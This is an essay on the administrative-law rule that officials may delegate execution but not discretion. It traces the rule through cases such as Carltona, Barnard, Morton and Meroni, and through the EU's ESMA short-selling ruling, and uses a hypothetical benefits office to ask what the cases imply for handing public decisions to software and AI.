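# Delegating execution versus delegating discretion in administrative law, and what it implies for decisions handed to AI

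## The rule that a delegate may not delegate

Administrative law governs how ministers, agencies and local authorities use the powers that legislatures give them, including how far they may pass those powers to somebody else. As a rough rule, judges in several countries let an official hand over the carrying out of a decision fairly freely, but require the legislature's permission to hand over the choice itself. Lawyers usually trace this rule to the Latin maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, "a delegate cannot delegate". The European Union has its own version in the Meroni ruling (1958), and some legislatures have recently written a similar distinction into statutes on decisions by software.

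Public bodies now use software, including AI systems, for work that clerks and caseworkers used to do, and some of that work involves making choices. The rule that officials may delegate execution but not discretion could help decide which tasks to give these systems, depending on what the two terms mean and how strictly judges have enforced the distinction when people delegate to other people. Judges have enforced it less strictly than the rule suggests.

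### Three jobs in a benefits office

A legislature grants a power by naming who holds it. For example, an Act may provide that "the Secretary of State may" grant licences, or that "the local board shall" consider complaints. Without such words, an official has no more legal power to do these things than a private citizen. *Delegation* is the transfer of a legal power to decide from the body that holds it to another. The official named in the Act already holds a delegated power, so passing it on is *subdelegation*, though English judges mostly call both "delegation".

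Suppose the director of a benefits office has three jobs under an Act. The first is to compute each claimant's weekly payment from the claimant's income and a table in the regulations. Anyone with the payslips and the table can find the one right answer. This is *execution*, which means applying criteria that someone else has fixed, so that anyone can check the result against them.

Her second job concerns people whom the office has overpaid. The Act provides that she may waive the debt if repayment would cause hardship. Sensible people could disagree about whether a man is in hardship if he can repay only by leaving the heating off until March, and the law leaves her some latitude in judging whether he meets such a vague condition. This latitude is called a *margin of assessment* (*Beurteilungsspielraum* in German law). Once she has found hardship, the word "may" still leaves her free to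 waive the debt or collect it. This legal freedom to choose between two or more lawful outcomes is called *discretion*. An office could separate the two tasks by buying a program that estimates hardship and leaving the waiver decision to a person.

The third job is to decide which claimants to investigate first. The Act provides only that the director may investigate, and she has staff for a few hundred cases out of many thousands. Almost any sensible order is lawful, so this job also involves a lot of discretion. To people in the office, though, it looks like managing a queue, and they don't notify claimants of their place in it.

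An *automated decision* is one where software settles any of the three without a person deciding the individual case, and the result has legal effect. A *sign-off* is a person's formal approval of an outcome that someone or something else prepared.

### A misprint and a presumption

Duff and Whiteside (1929), in *Delegata Potestas Non Potest Delegari*, found the maxim among medieval commentators on Roman and church law, who used it to mean that a judge who had received a case from a superior could not pass it on to a third person. They argue that it caught on in English law because of a printing error. In the manuscripts of Bracton, the thirteenth-century treatise on the common law, the king cannot delegate jurisdiction so completely that he loses his own. The printed edition of 1569 had *non* where the manuscripts have *nec*, which turned a remark about the king's reserve power into a ban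 on delegating delegated jurisdiction. Sir Edward Coke very probably read the passage that way, a popular book of maxims cited Coke in 1753, and by 1839 the American judge Joseph Story was giving the rule as a general principle of agency. Keyes, in *From Delegatus to the Duty to Make Law* (1987), instead credits Bracton himself with broadening a Roman rule about agents.

Story based the rule on trust. The principal chose this agent for her ability and integrity, and did not choose the substitute. The same reason explains an exception that Duff and Whiteside found in the older cases. No general rule stopped an agent from sending somebody else to do a task that called for no judgment, only "mere ministerial acts". This exception grew into the rule that one may delegate execution but not discretion.

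John Willis's *Delegatus Non Potest Delegare* (*Canadian Bar Review*, 1943), which courts still cite, argues that the maxim is a presumption about what a statute means, not a rule of law. When an Act gives a discretion to a named body, the reader first assumes that the body must exercise it personally, then looks for signs that the legislature would have accepted "or any person authorized by it". Some Acts give express authority to subdelegate. Otherwise, the court looks for implied authority in the Act's scope and purpose, weighing the value of having the named body exercise its own judgment against how government works in practice and the most convenient way to get the job done.

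Willis cites an 1880 case in which inspectors of nuisances had the power to "procure" samples of suspect food. A shopkeeper argued that the inspector had to come to the shop himself. The judges disagreed, because inspectors had many duties and the Act would hardly function if they had to collect every sample in person. By contrast, in a 1936 case, a judge refused to let the General Medical Council leave the discipline of dentists to its executive committee, even though statute allowed the Council to act through such a committee, because the decision mattered too much to the dentist and the profession.

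The sample case looks like execution and the dentist case like discretion, but courts have sometimes allowed even broad discretion to be delegated. In 1943 the Supreme Court of Canada let the federal cabinet pass its wartime power to make regulations on chemicals to an official controller. Making regulations is among the most discretionary things a government does. Most of the judges based the authority to delegate on the circumstances of the war and hardly at all on the wording of the statute. Willis thought that courts dealing with modern government usually read permission to delegate into the statute, though he admitted it was hard to predict when they would. He also thought the presumption covered everyone with a statutory power to do anything, down to the man who serves a warrant to seize goods. On that view the maxim applies to execution too, but courts find permission to delegate it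 more easily.

### Advice, contractors and tools

The rule applies only when someone has passed on a power, and much ordinary help doesn't count. An official who receives an adviser's recommendation still makes the choice. In Willis's example, a Minister of Justice who signs an order suppressing a newspaper on his subordinates' recommendation delegates nothing, even though he has no knowledge of the matter himself. Leaving the legwork to staff isn't delegation either. Estates Gazette reported that the court rejected a complaint by the estate agents Cottrell & Rothon that two commissioners had left parts of an investigation of the firm to subordinates.

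An authority avoids delegating its discretion by keeping enough control over individual decisions that it can be said to have turned its own mind to them. Being able to take the power back at any time is not enough, because delegation never meant giving a power up for good. Willis compares two local government cases. In one, a council was found to have delegated its power because it let its officers decide matters independently and asked only for a quarterly report of how many cases they had decided. In the other, an officer acted alone in a particular case, the authority later ratified his action without looking into it, and the court accepted this as the authority's own approval. So a fairly cursory sign-off has sometimes been enough. In *R. v. Beaverbones & Richardson*, a Canadian judge would hardly have called it subdelegation if a regional head had merely told a junior to sign orders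 on which the head had already decided. But the junior was making the decisions, so it was subdelegation.

If the benefits office pays a contractor to type in payslips and run them against the table, the contractor supplies only labour. It has no power over any claimant, and the office can check every figure. If the office pays the contractor to "process" waiver requests and sends out whatever the contractor concludes, it has subdelegated the power to decide waivers, whatever the contract calls the work.

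Only persons and public bodies hold legal powers, so strictly nobody can delegate to a calculator or an AI model. People use the word anyway, and so did a Quebec court in 2026, which applied the maxim to an arbitrator who had let AI write his reasons, according to *Delegatus Non Potest Delegare*, a note by the law firm Torkin Manes. The more precise concern is who set the criteria inside the tool. A program that runs the payment table uses the legislature's criteria, but one that scores hardship uses somebody's view of what hardship is. If that view came from a supplier's engineer, the director has let an outsider decide a matter that the Act left to her.

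### Carltona: the official as the minister

English judges have found a very large way round the maxim. The UK Supreme Court recounts the facts of the Carltona case in *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020). Wartime regulations empowered the Commissioners of Works to requisition property. The First Commissioner was a minister, and an assistant secretary, a civil servant in his ministry, decided to take over a factory. The owners, Carltona Ltd, argued that a commissioner had to decide in person.

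The Court of Appeal rejected this in 1943. Lord Greene's first reason was volume: ministers have too many functions to attend to them all personally, and there had been thousands of requisitions. His second reason was constitutional: an official's decision is the minister's decision, because the minister answers for it in Parliament, and also answers there for giving important work to somebody too junior to do it properly. In *R v Secretary of State for Justice* (2015), a case about solitary confinement, the Supreme Court explained that this is neither agency nor, strictly, delegation, since a delegate normally acts in his own name. Molot's *The Carltona Doctrine and the Recent Amendments to the Interpretation Act* describes it as a special exception to the maxim for ministers. Either way, the official may exercise the whole discretion, including the judgement needed to requisition a factory.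 Within a government department, an official's power to decide therefore depends very little on whether the task is execution or discretion, and almost entirely on the chain of responsibility up to Parliament.

The principle does not extend beyond that chain. In the solitary confinement case, the prison rules let a governor segregate a prisoner for up to 72 hours and required the Secretary of State's authority for anything longer. Managers inside the prisons had been signing the extensions. The Supreme Court held that Carltona could not cover this practice, because governors hold an independent office under statute and the rule was meant to bring in someone from outside the prison.

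Judges disagree about whether the gravity of a decision matters too. In 1976 Brightman J saw no basis for a legal distinction on that ground, though the power before him, to petition for the winding-up of a company, could ruin a business. Lord Kerr thought him wrong in *Adams*, a case about detention without trial. In July 1973 a junior minister had signed an interim custody order against Gerry Adams, later the president of Sinn Féin, under a law that applied "where it appears to the Secretary of State" that someone was involved in terrorism. There was no evidence that the Secretary of State had looked at the case. Lord Kerr's provisional view was that courts should consider the framework of the legislation, its language and the importance of the subject matter, with no presumption in favour of Carltona. He found that the language of this law unmistakably required the Secretary of State to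 decide personally. He also noted that the next government's Secretary of State had considered every such order himself, which showed that the number of orders did not make this impractical. The order was therefore invalid, and Adams's convictions for trying to escape from custody were quashed. Paul Daly, in *Escape from Carltona*, thinks the passage on serious consequences only made explicit what had been implicit before.

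In a written statement to the UK Parliament in November 2025, the government called the ruling erroneous and defended two clauses of its Northern Ireland Troubles Bill that would treat such orders as valid. It was still arguing for the bill in the Lords on 19 May 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's record.

The Carltona principle, under which an official's decision counts as the minister's own, only partly fits the output of a program. Lord Greene's point that ministers have too many decisions to make them all personally applies just as well to programs. The rest of his reasoning fits badly, because he had in mind "responsible officials" whom a minister picks for their experience, and a program is not a servant of the Crown. A minister could still answer in Parliament for a program. The safer reading is that an official must adopt the output before it becomes the minister's decision,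 and much then depends on what adopting it involves.

### Barnard: a power that had to stay put

The maxim still has force outside government departments, as in the Court of Appeal's *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953). In April 1950 an employer in the Port of London wanted its lightermen, who worked the barges, to load bulk raw sugar on new shifts. They refused, citing their customary hours, and the employer reported them to the local dock labour board. Under a 1947 scheme the board could suspend or dismiss dock workers, and by law half its members represented the workers and half the employers. The board never saw the reports. Its port manager suspended the men for seven days without pay, before their time to send in an explanation had run out. Ninety-one of their colleagues stopped work, and the stoppage then spread to much of the port.

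The port manager had held this power himself under a wartime order. After 1947 the board recorded in its minutes that he should carry on, except that he needed its permission to dismiss a man on the spot. He was to report weekly, but the board did not meet that often, and it received a list of punishments already imposed.

The trial judge saw nothing wrong, reasoning that there might be 2,000 cases a year and the board could not possibly meet on each. The Court of Appeal disagreed. The scheme contained no express power to subdelegate discipline, and the judges would not imply one, because the scheme had deliberately taken discipline from an official and given it to a balanced board. Singleton LJ did not think too much work would excuse the board. Denning LJ thought the work quite manageable if the quorum were fixed at two, one member from each side, and each pair sat for a day in its week.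 The board could not validate the suspensions by approving them afterwards, because a body cannot ratify what it had no power to authorise. The suspensions were nullities, and the men's failed appeals to a tribunal did not make them valid. In 1957 the House of Lords reached the same result in *Vine v National Dock Labour Board*, where a board had passed its power to dismiss a worker to a disciplinary committee.

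Denning LJ drew a different line from the slogan's. He reasoned that a body can often delegate an administrative function but rarely a judicial one, which here meant hearing a charge against someone and deciding the punishment. In the benefits office, that line would restrict delegation of the debt waiver more than delegation of the investigation queue. Deciding a waiver means judging one person's case on its facts, while ordering a queue is administration, however much choice it involves.

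Neither the lightermen nor Adams knew at the time that the wrong person had decided, because from outside such a decision looks the same as one made by the right person. The lightermen found out from minutes that the board disclosed as the trial was opening. Adams found out in 2009 from a legal opinion that the government had released under its thirty-year rule.

### Canada: little discretion, or clear criteria

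Canadian courts have done the most to turn the distinction into a test. Keyes describes a 1953 case about a town that closed its petrol stations at night unless they held a permit. The Supreme Court of Canada allowed the city clerk to issue permits by rotation from a list. But it struck down his power to remove anyone who, on "evidence satisfactory to the city clerk", had failed to stay open when required. The council could specify which facts would lose a station its permit, but it needed express authority to let one man judge, on whatever evidence satisfied him, whether those facts existed. So even plain fact-finding can fail to count as execution if others have nothing to check it against. Six years later the Court struck down a Montreal by-law that made a restaurant's liquor licence depend on the approval of the director of police, with no standard to guide him.

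The modern statement of the rule comes from the Federal Court of Canada's decision in *Morton v. Minister of Fisheries and Oceans* (2015). Canadian regulations allow the fisheries minister to license a transfer of live fish only if the fish have no disease that may harm the conservation of fish. Marine Harvest held a licence to move young salmon from its hatchery to pens in the sea off British Columbia. One condition of the licence was that deaths from infectious disease at the hatchery had not exceeded 1% a day for any four days running. Another ruled out stock known to have had any disease on a list. But if the fish failed either condition, the company could still move them, provided that its own vet had reviewed the records and "deemed the transfer to be low risk". The biologist Alexandra Morton sued after fish from one transfer tested positive for a virus.

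Rennie J first found that the minister had subdelegated, because in practice the company determined whether a transfer could go ahead. The judge held that the presumption against subdelegation does not apply where the task involves no significant degree of discretion or independent judgment, but that it applied here because the vet exercised real judgment. Express or implied statutory authority can rebut the presumption, and the judge found implied authority in the size and complexity of the department's mandate.

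The minister still lost, at a third step. An authorised subdelegation must come with objective criteria that guide the decision, and the minister must keep supervisory control. "Low risk" was undefined, so it was unclear whether it meant risk to the farmed fish, to wild salmon or to people who eat them, and over what period. The company conceded that its staff had considered only the disease in the particular tank. The minister pointed out that the vet's written confirmation had to stay on file, but the judge replied that this came too late because the fish were already in the sea.

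This is only a trial court's judgment, and the judge had already struck the condition down on another ground, that it allowed what the regulations forbade. Long before, Keyes had warned that courts have no measure of how much detail is enough and may end up meddling by demanding more. He would often leave the amount of detail to the body that holds the power.

Still, it is the most usable version of the old distinction, and it sorts the jobs in the benefits office reasonably well. Software may run the payment table, because the presumption never comes into play. For the debt waiver, the director would need at least implied authority, a definition of hardship that somebody other than the software could apply, and a check before the office collects the money. The investigation queue falls between the two. It involves plenty of discretion and needs criteria, but a supervisor can call off an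 investigation that should never have begun, whereas a catch of Pacific salmon cannot be reversed. The test is also somewhat circular, because the more exactly the director defines hardship, the less judgment she hands over, until she is subdelegating only execution.

### Fettering: nothing delegated, and still unlawful

An official who delegates nothing can still err by *fettering* their discretion, which means following a rule or another's instruction so rigidly that they never exercise it. Willis discusses some early cases of fettering under the heading of delegation. In 1902 a London council with a power to award compensation adopted the Treasury's scale without judging the amounts for itself. In 1921 a court found that a county council had given its power away by licensing cinemas on condition that they show only films certified by the film censors. In 1925 a court upheld the same kind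 of condition because the council had reserved the right to waive it.

The leading English decisions came half a century later. In *Lavender* (1970) a company wanted to dig gravel on good farmland and appealed to the Minister of Housing for planning permission. His policy was to refuse such permission unless the Minister of Agriculture had no objection. The Minister of Agriculture objected, and the refusal letter gave that as the reason. The High Court quashed the refusal. The housing minister could have a policy and give his colleague's opinion great weight, but he had let the objection decide an appeal that Parliament had made his responsibility.

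*British Oxygen* (1971) reached the opposite result. The Board of Trade could make grants towards new industrial plant, but had a rule against paying for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The Board refused it a grant for them, and the House of Lords upheld the refusal. Lord Reid observed that a ministry with many similar applications is bound to develop a policy, which may be so precise that it could be called a rule. That is lawful as long as the ministry will listen to anyone with something new to say.

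Suppose the benefits office buys a program that marks each waiver request "waive" or "collect", and an official signs the result. The Act still names the director, the official acts for her, and no power has been transferred. By Willis's account, signing somebody else's recommendation isn't delegation, and the old ratification case suggests that the signer need not have examined it closely. A lawyer relying only on the maxim would probably have to accept this arrangement. But if the official signs "collect" because the program produced "collect", she has fettered her discretion. Her position is close to the housing minister's, with the program in place of the Minister of Agriculture, and the decision is unlawful even if the program's answer was sensible.

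*British Oxygen* also indicates how she could avoid fettering her discretion. She may follow the program in ordinary cases, but when a claimant writes that his disabled brother moved in last week, and the program has no field for brothers, she has to read the letter and be able to act on it. This does not apply to the payment table, which she must obey because it leaves her no discretion to fetter. The requirement is in tension with *Morton*, so the director needs criteria that are tight enough to make the subdelegation proper but still allow exceptions, because criteria that nobody may ever depart from fetter the discretion.

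Improper delegation is hard to prove. The housing minister's letter showed that he had delegated his decision, but a careful office will not send letters like that. If officials agree with the program 99 times in 100, the program may be good, or the officials may be too tired to check it. A court would learn more from how many minutes each official has per case, whether the screen shows the grounds for the recommendation, and what happened to the last person who overrode it.

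## Meroni (1958): the scrap-metal ruling

A legislature that dislikes how judges apply the maxim can pass an Act that lets the official delegate. In the European Union the distinction between execution and discretion is harder to override, because the Court of Justice took it from a founding treaty. It did so on 13 June 1958 in *Meroni v High Authority* (Cases 9/56 and 10/56), a pair of almost identical rulings about the price of scrap iron. The resulting rule, the *Meroni doctrine*, limits transfers of discretionary power to bodies that the Treaties do not provide for.

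### A levy on scrap

The European Coal and Steel Community was the first of the organisations that became the EU, and its executive, the High Authority, was the forerunner of today's Commission. In the mid-1950s the Community's steelmakers needed more scrap than they could buy at home, and imported scrap cost more. To keep the home price from rising to the import price, the High Authority made all the steel companies share the extra cost of the imports.

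In an invented example, home scrap costs 30 a tonne and imported scrap 50, and the steelmakers together buy 300 tonnes at home and 100 abroad. Refunding the difference on the imports costs 100 × 20 = 2,000, which is 5 for each of the 400 tonnes. A firm that buys at home pays 30 plus a contribution of 5. An importer pays 50, gets 20 back and contributes 5, so both pay 35 a tonne.

Two companies under Belgian private law, the "Brussels agencies", ran the scheme. They set the contribution rate and requested payment. If a firm did not pay, the High Authority could issue an enforceable decision against it. On 24 October 1956 it issued two such decisions against a pair of Italian sister companies called Meroni. The companies asked the Court to annul the decisions, mainly because nobody had told them how the agencies had calculated the sums.

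Patrin (2021) went through the court file for *The Court of Justice in the Archives Project*. According to that file, Meroni also complained that a private association gathered the Italian statistics. Large Italian steelmakers had founded the association, and their representatives sat on its board. Meroni said that charges on this scale would ruin small firms and leave the market to the large ones.

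The High Authority first argued that it had adopted the agencies' figures as they stood and could not explain them without interfering in another body's powers. It also argued that firms could not challenge the agencies' deliberations directly, which left Meroni with nobody to argue against. The judges remarked that the High Authority was using the agencies "as a shield". An official relies on the same defence when she tells a claimant that the system produced the score and that she has nothing to add.

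After a law professor, Alberto Trabucchi, joined its side in the summer of 1957, the High Authority changed its argument. It now said that the real decision was the general one that had set up the scheme, and that everything afterwards had only applied the criteria in it. This amounts to saying that the agencies were only executing that decision. Patrin (2021), in *Meroni Behind the Scenes*, finds that the judges barely considered the new argument, and she leaves open whether they would have ruled differently if the High Authority had made it from the start.

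### When responsibility moves

The invented calculation would be execution if somebody had fixed the inputs, such as which prices to average and over which months. Karl Roemer, the Advocate General, who gave the judges an independent opinion, found that nobody had. The High Authority's general decisions let the agencies set the rate without criteria for checking it or any duty to give reasons or publish the data. Roemer thought that the Treaty neither allowed nor prohibited delegation, but that firms had to keep the same legal protection whoever made the decision. They had lost it here, so he advised the judges to annul.

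The judges could have stopped there, but they also asked whether the High Authority could delegate to private bodies at all. They held that it could delegate "clearly defined executive powers", whose use a court can review strictly against objective criteria that the delegator has set. Delegating such powers makes no appreciable difference to the result. The High Authority could not delegate discretion wide enough to make actual economic policy. In that case the delegate's choices replace the delegator's, which the judges called "an actual transfer of responsibility".

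If the High Authority had set both the formula and the inputs for the scrap levy, a firm that disliked its bill could recheck the arithmetic. If the arithmetic was right, the firm's objection would be to the formula, and so to the High Authority. If the agencies instead chose the inputs as they saw fit, only they could explain why the rate was 5 rather than 3, and the High Authority would have no view of its own to defend.

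The published law report of *Meronie & Co. v. The High Authority* (1958), which misspells the company's name, lists "Distinction between delegation of discretion and delegation of execution" among the points decided by the Court of Justice of the European Coal and Steel Community. This is close to the rule in *Morton*, the Canadian salmon case, under which a minister with statutory authority may delegate real judgment if he sets criteria and keeps control. In *Meroni*, however, criteria and control are conditions for delegating execution, and they cannot make it lawful to delegate a wide discretion.

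Scholars disagree about how much discretion the ruling lets an institution delegate. Griller and Orator argued that only the basic policy choices have to stay with the institution, which leaves a delegate some discretion over the rest. Chamon's 2010 article *EU agencies* replies that the Court ruled out delegating discretionary powers. In the benefits office, the "economic policy" wording counts most strongly against delegating the order of the investigation queue, because that order determines which sort of claimant the office pursues, and that is policy. Denning LJ's test in the dock labour case, by contrast, counted most strongly against delegating the debt waiver.

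Chamon argues that a body with a single well-defined job can still hold extensive powers within it. He was responding to Van Ooik, another scholar, who thought the EU's trade mark office safe under *Meroni* because it had a strict mandate to examine applications against criteria in a regulation. Chamon cites a 2008 judgment in which the General Court allowed the EU office that grants rights in new plant varieties the same wide latitude on complex questions that it allows the Commission. Public bodies often describe an AI system by its one task, such as ranking applicants, but even a small, well-defined ranking task may depend on somebody's choice of what makes a good applicant.

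### The other conditions

An authority cannot delegate a power different from the one it holds. The High Authority had to explain its decisions and publish data, so it could not create a body that was free to charge firms without doing either. The judges therefore held that the agencies also had to meet the requirements that would have applied if the High Authority had set the rate itself. By the same logic, an office that must give reasons when a clerk refuses a waiver would still have to give them when a program does.

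Delegation must also be express. Kozina, Martinić and Mihalić, in *The Delegation of Executive Powers to EU Agencies*, stress that nobody may presume it, even where the institution is entitled to delegate. The judges did infer the entitlement itself from the Treaty's general objectives, although no article granted it. Pelkmans and Simoncini describe the modern doctrine in terms close to the Latin maxim: the member states gave powers to the EU, and one cannot presume that the EU may hand them on without an explicit decision. On this view, if office staff started by consulting a tool and gradually came to obey it, that would not count as a delegation, and nobody would have had authority to decide.

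Finally, the delegator has to supervise how the delegate uses the power. Griller and Orator wanted to give agencies more discretion under tighter control, but Chamon argues that the Commission could control an expert agency properly only if it had matching expertise, and then it would hardly need the agency. Without that expertise, its control would be nominal. He thinks this already happens with agencies that formally only advise, because the Commission generally cannot assess their advice well enough to do more than approve it.

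The difficulty is smaller for execution, because checking a result against fixed criteria usually takes less skill than producing it. A benefits office can recompute a sample of payments by hand. But if it bought a program to score hardship because its staff could not judge hardship consistently, it has no comparable way to check the scores.

### Institutional balance

The judges relied on Article 3 of the Coal and Steel Treaty, which lists the Community's aims, to explain why discretion could not be handed to an outside body. These aims can conflict, as when low prices now endanger regular supplies later, and the judges accepted that reconciling them case by case takes real discretion. But Article 3 gives that job to the Community's institutions, each within its own powers. The Treaty names those institutions, starting with the High Authority, and a scrap fund is not among them. The judges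 saw this "balance of powers" as a guarantee for the firms subject to the Treaty, and held that delegating discretion to an outside body would make the guarantee ineffective.

Lawyers now call the principle *institutional balance*. It requires each institution to act within its Treaty powers and to respect those of the others. *Institutional balance*, a page on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law site, traces the principle to *Meroni*. The judges introduced it themselves. Patrin did not find it in the parties' submissions, and Roemer had not mentioned it.

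An ordinary law can displace the maxim but not this limit, because the limit rests on the Treaty. The EU's legislature, the Parliament and the Council, gets its own powers from the Treaties and cannot enlarge them with a regulation. If it gives an outside body too much discretion, the Court can annul the regulation. In 2005, in *Alliance for Natural Health*, the Court even applied the limit to powers that the legislature had given to the Commission, itself a Treaty institution. Van Ooik concluded that agencies could get true discretionary powers only if the member states amended the Treaties.

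*Meroni* does not bind a national benefits office, whose legislature works under its own constitution. But it shows that the line between delegating execution and delegating discretion can be a limit that ordinary legislation cannot change. A British minister who wants software to exercise a discretion could ask Parliament for an Act allowing it, whereas if EU judges applied *Meroni* to software, a regulation could not give the Commission the same permission.

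The argument has weak points. Some scholars hold that *Meroni* has no bearing on most EU agencies, because their powers came from national administrations, not from an EU institution. Chamon adds that the Commission had its own reasons to favour a strict reading. The ruling drew little attention until the 1990s, when the EU began to create many agencies. The Commission, wary of rivals, then cited it in policy papers to keep the agencies weak. By 2010 there were about thirty agencies, and several scholars thought some of them already held more power than *Meroni* allowed.

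### Romano: no acts with the force of law

In *Romano v INAMI* (1981), the Court of Justice added a limit on the acts that a body outside the Treaties may adopt. A Brussels labour tribunal had referred a dispute over the exchange rate for calculating a migrant worker's pension. A commission of national officials that helped run the rules on migrant workers' social security had issued a decision on the subject. The Court held that the Council could not empower such a body to adopt acts having the force of law. The decision could therefore assist pension offices but not bind them. Choosing which date's exchange rate to use has little to do with economic policy, so a technical rule that might have passed under *Meroni* can still fail under *Romano*.

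European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU* (2014) reports that lawyers traced both rulings to institutional balance and to the risk that the Court would be unable to supervise what the delegate did. The worry about supervision has eased, since the Treaties now expressly let the EU courts review the acts of agencies, as Solicitors Journal's *Super-agencies and the regulation of financial markets* notes. In a 2014 case about an EU agency's power over short selling, the Court read both rulings more generously.

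A body can also get round *Romano* without meaning to. The EU's aviation safety agency publishes specifications that are not legally binding. Chamon reports that manufacturers follow them anyway, because otherwise they can't be reasonably sure that the agency will certify their products. Because the specifications are not binding, a firm that thinks one is wrong has few ways to challenge it. A person given a risk score that officials are free to ignore, but seldom do, is in much the same position.

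### A loyal and competent delegate

As the judgment is worded, it would have made no difference if the Brussels agencies had employed the best statisticians in Europe and wanted only to serve the High Authority. The passage on responsibility depends on whether the choices are the High Authority's or the delegate's, regardless of how good those choices are. The passage on balance depends on whether the Treaty established the body that receives the power.

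Story justified the maxim differently, by the principal's trust in her chosen agent, and a substitute with the same qualities at least partly meets that concern. Much of the debate about giving decisions to AI is about whether a system is accurate and reliably does what its operators want. Under *Meroni*, a system could meet both tests and still be the wrong choice.

The facts of the case make this reading less secure, because the real agencies were nothing like the imaginary ones. Patrin argues that the dispute would have looked very different with a neutral technical body in charge. Small firms were objecting to a scheme run mostly by their biggest competitors, and several of the judges cared about fair competition. Yet the judges could have based the ruling on the complaint of discrimination. According to Patrin, they recast it as a question of how much power the High Authority had delegated.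 So bias probably explains why the judges were worried, but the rule they wrote applies even where there is no bias.

A more serious objection is that later writers misread the purpose of the balance. Chamon thinks they treat it as a rule about the institutions' respective powers, when the Court's concern in 1958 was that private firms should be able to get a decision reviewed. The *Assessment ECJ Case C 270 12 and relevance for the SRM* (2014), a legal analysis, similarly treats the fault in *Meroni* as moving powers beyond political and legal control. If they are right, an outside delegate who gives reasons, publishes its data and answers to a court might be acceptable even with some discretion. Roemer would probably have accepted that. The delegate's loyalty and competence would still be irrelevant, because the safeguard is that the person affected can find out why the decision went against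 him and have someone overturn it.

The hardest case is a delegate that always chooses what the delegator would have chosen. Suppose a program is trained on ten years of the director's waiver decisions and agrees with her on 98 of every 100 old files. It has not replaced her choices in those files, but this is no help because she has already decided them. She has made no choice yet on a new file, so the program can only predict one, and a claimant who loses has no criterion of hers to check the prediction against. If she can say what she counts as hardship, she could fix this by writing it down and having the program apply it.

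## The 2014 ruling on ESMA's power over short selling

The Brussels agencies in *Meroni* had no criteria that anyone could hold them to, so the judges did not have to decide what happens when a legislature gives an outside body real choices and also writes down limits on them. The Court of Justice faced that question in *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (Case C-270/12), which it decided on 22 January 2014. The case concerned the power of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU agency that oversees financial markets, to decide whether to stop traders across Europe from betting on falling prices.

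### Selling borrowed shares

A short seller sells shares she does not own, hoping to buy them back for less. Suppose a bank's shares cost €20 each. She borrows 100 from a pension fund, sells them for €2,000 and promises to return 100 shares later. If the price drops to €15, she buys 100 for €1,500 and keeps €500, less a fee for the loan. If the price rises to €26, she has to pay €2,600 and loses €600. She can gain at most €2,000, while her possible losses are unlimited.

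Short selling lets people who think a company is overvalued act on that view, which tends to correct the price. It also adds to trading, which makes it easier for others to buy and sell. Regulators worry about it mostly during market panics. If many people short a bank at once, its share price falls, other shareholders sell because of the fall, and depositors may see the drop as a sign that the bank is in trouble.

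After the financial crisis the EU adopted Regulation 236/2012, which harmonised the national rules on short selling. National authorities can restrict the practice in an emergency, and Article 28 lets ESMA do so itself when they have not done enough.

### What Article 28 allows

The article, available on ESMA's website, lets ESMA give two kinds of order. One requires people to report their net short positions (what they have sold short minus what they hold) to a national authority or disclose them to the public. The other prohibits or sets conditions on short sales and other transactions that pay off when the price of something else falls. ESMA may exempt some traders, such as market makers, which are firms that stand ready to buy and sell all day.

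ESMA can use this power only if something threatens the integrity or orderly functioning of financial markets, or the stability of all or part of the EU's financial system, and the threat has cross-border implications. National authorities must also have either taken no action against the threat or taken action that does not adequately address it.

ESMA must then consider how far the order would significantly address the threat or help national authorities monitor it. It must also consider whether the order would create a risk of regulatory arbitrage, where traders move business to places with looser rules, and whether it would harm market efficiency out of proportion to its benefits.

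Before acting, ESMA must consult the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU financial system as a whole, and notify the national authorities concerned, normally at least 24 hours ahead. It must publish the order with its reasons and evidence. The order applies only to trades made after it takes effect, and it overrides earlier national measures. ESMA must review the order at least every three months, and the order lapses if ESMA does not renew it by then.

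### The UK's four arguments

The UK asked the Court to annul Article 28. European Law Blog suspected that the government cared more about its financial industry than about the constitutional balance of powers, but its arguments were constitutional. *Assessment of the Judgment of the European Court of Justice* (Repasi, 2014) sets them out in the order the judges addressed them.

Relying on *Meroni*, the UK first argued that ESMA had received a very large measure of discretion and that this discretion was political. The judges replied that the agencies in *Meroni* were private-law companies, whereas the EU legislature had created ESMA (paragraph 43), and that various conditions and criteria limited ESMA's discretion (paragraph 45). They concluded that ESMA's powers were "precisely delineated" and open to review by a court (paragraph 53).

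The judges rejected the argument based on *Romano*, which bars outside bodies from adopting acts that have the force of law. This argument had seemed stronger, since a ban on short selling binds everyone who trades. But Articles 263 and 277 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union now let people challenge acts "of general application" by EU agencies, and the judges inferred that agencies may adopt such acts (paragraph 65). Repasi concludes that the Lisbon Treaty, which added these words, had in effect overruled *Romano*.

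The UK next argued that Articles 290 and 291 of the same Treaty prevented the legislature from giving an agency powers of this kind, because neither mentions agencies. Article 290 lets the legislature empower the Commission to supplement or amend non-essential parts of a law. Article 291 covers powers to implement EU law, which normally go to the Commission and occasionally to the Council. The judges accepted that no Treaty provision provides for giving powers to an agency, but thought that several provisions presuppose it (paragraph 79). Article 28 of the short selling regulation fitted neither Treaty article (paragraph 83). It belonged to a set of rules that gave national authorities and ESMA, which have a high level of expertise, the means to deal with a crisis (paragraph 85). The judges therefore concluded that it did not undermine Articles 290 and 291 (paragraph 86).

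The UK's remaining objection concerned Article 114, the legal basis for the whole regulation, which lets the EU harmonise national laws for the sake of the internal market. The UK argued that this did not cover an agency's power to issue orders to particular firms. The judges gave the legislature latitude in choosing how to harmonise (paragraph 102). The legislature could leave implementation to an agency, especially where the measures depended on expertise and a quick response (paragraph 105), and harmonisation could include individual measures about particular products (paragraph 106). Since Article 28 was meant to prevent divergent national measures from obstructing the market (paragraph 114), Article 114 was a proper basis for it (paragraph 117).

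### Where the Court left its Advocate General

In September 2013, Advocate General Niilo Jääskinen advised the judges to annul Article 28, but not because of the discretion it gave ESMA. He wrote that the Court must balance the benefits of independent agencies against the danger of "uncontrollable centres of arbitrary power" (paragraph 19 of his Opinion), and he found that ESMA's power met the *Meroni* conditions. *Mellowing Meroni* (Pelkmans and Simoncini, 2014) points out that the judges also found those conditions met.

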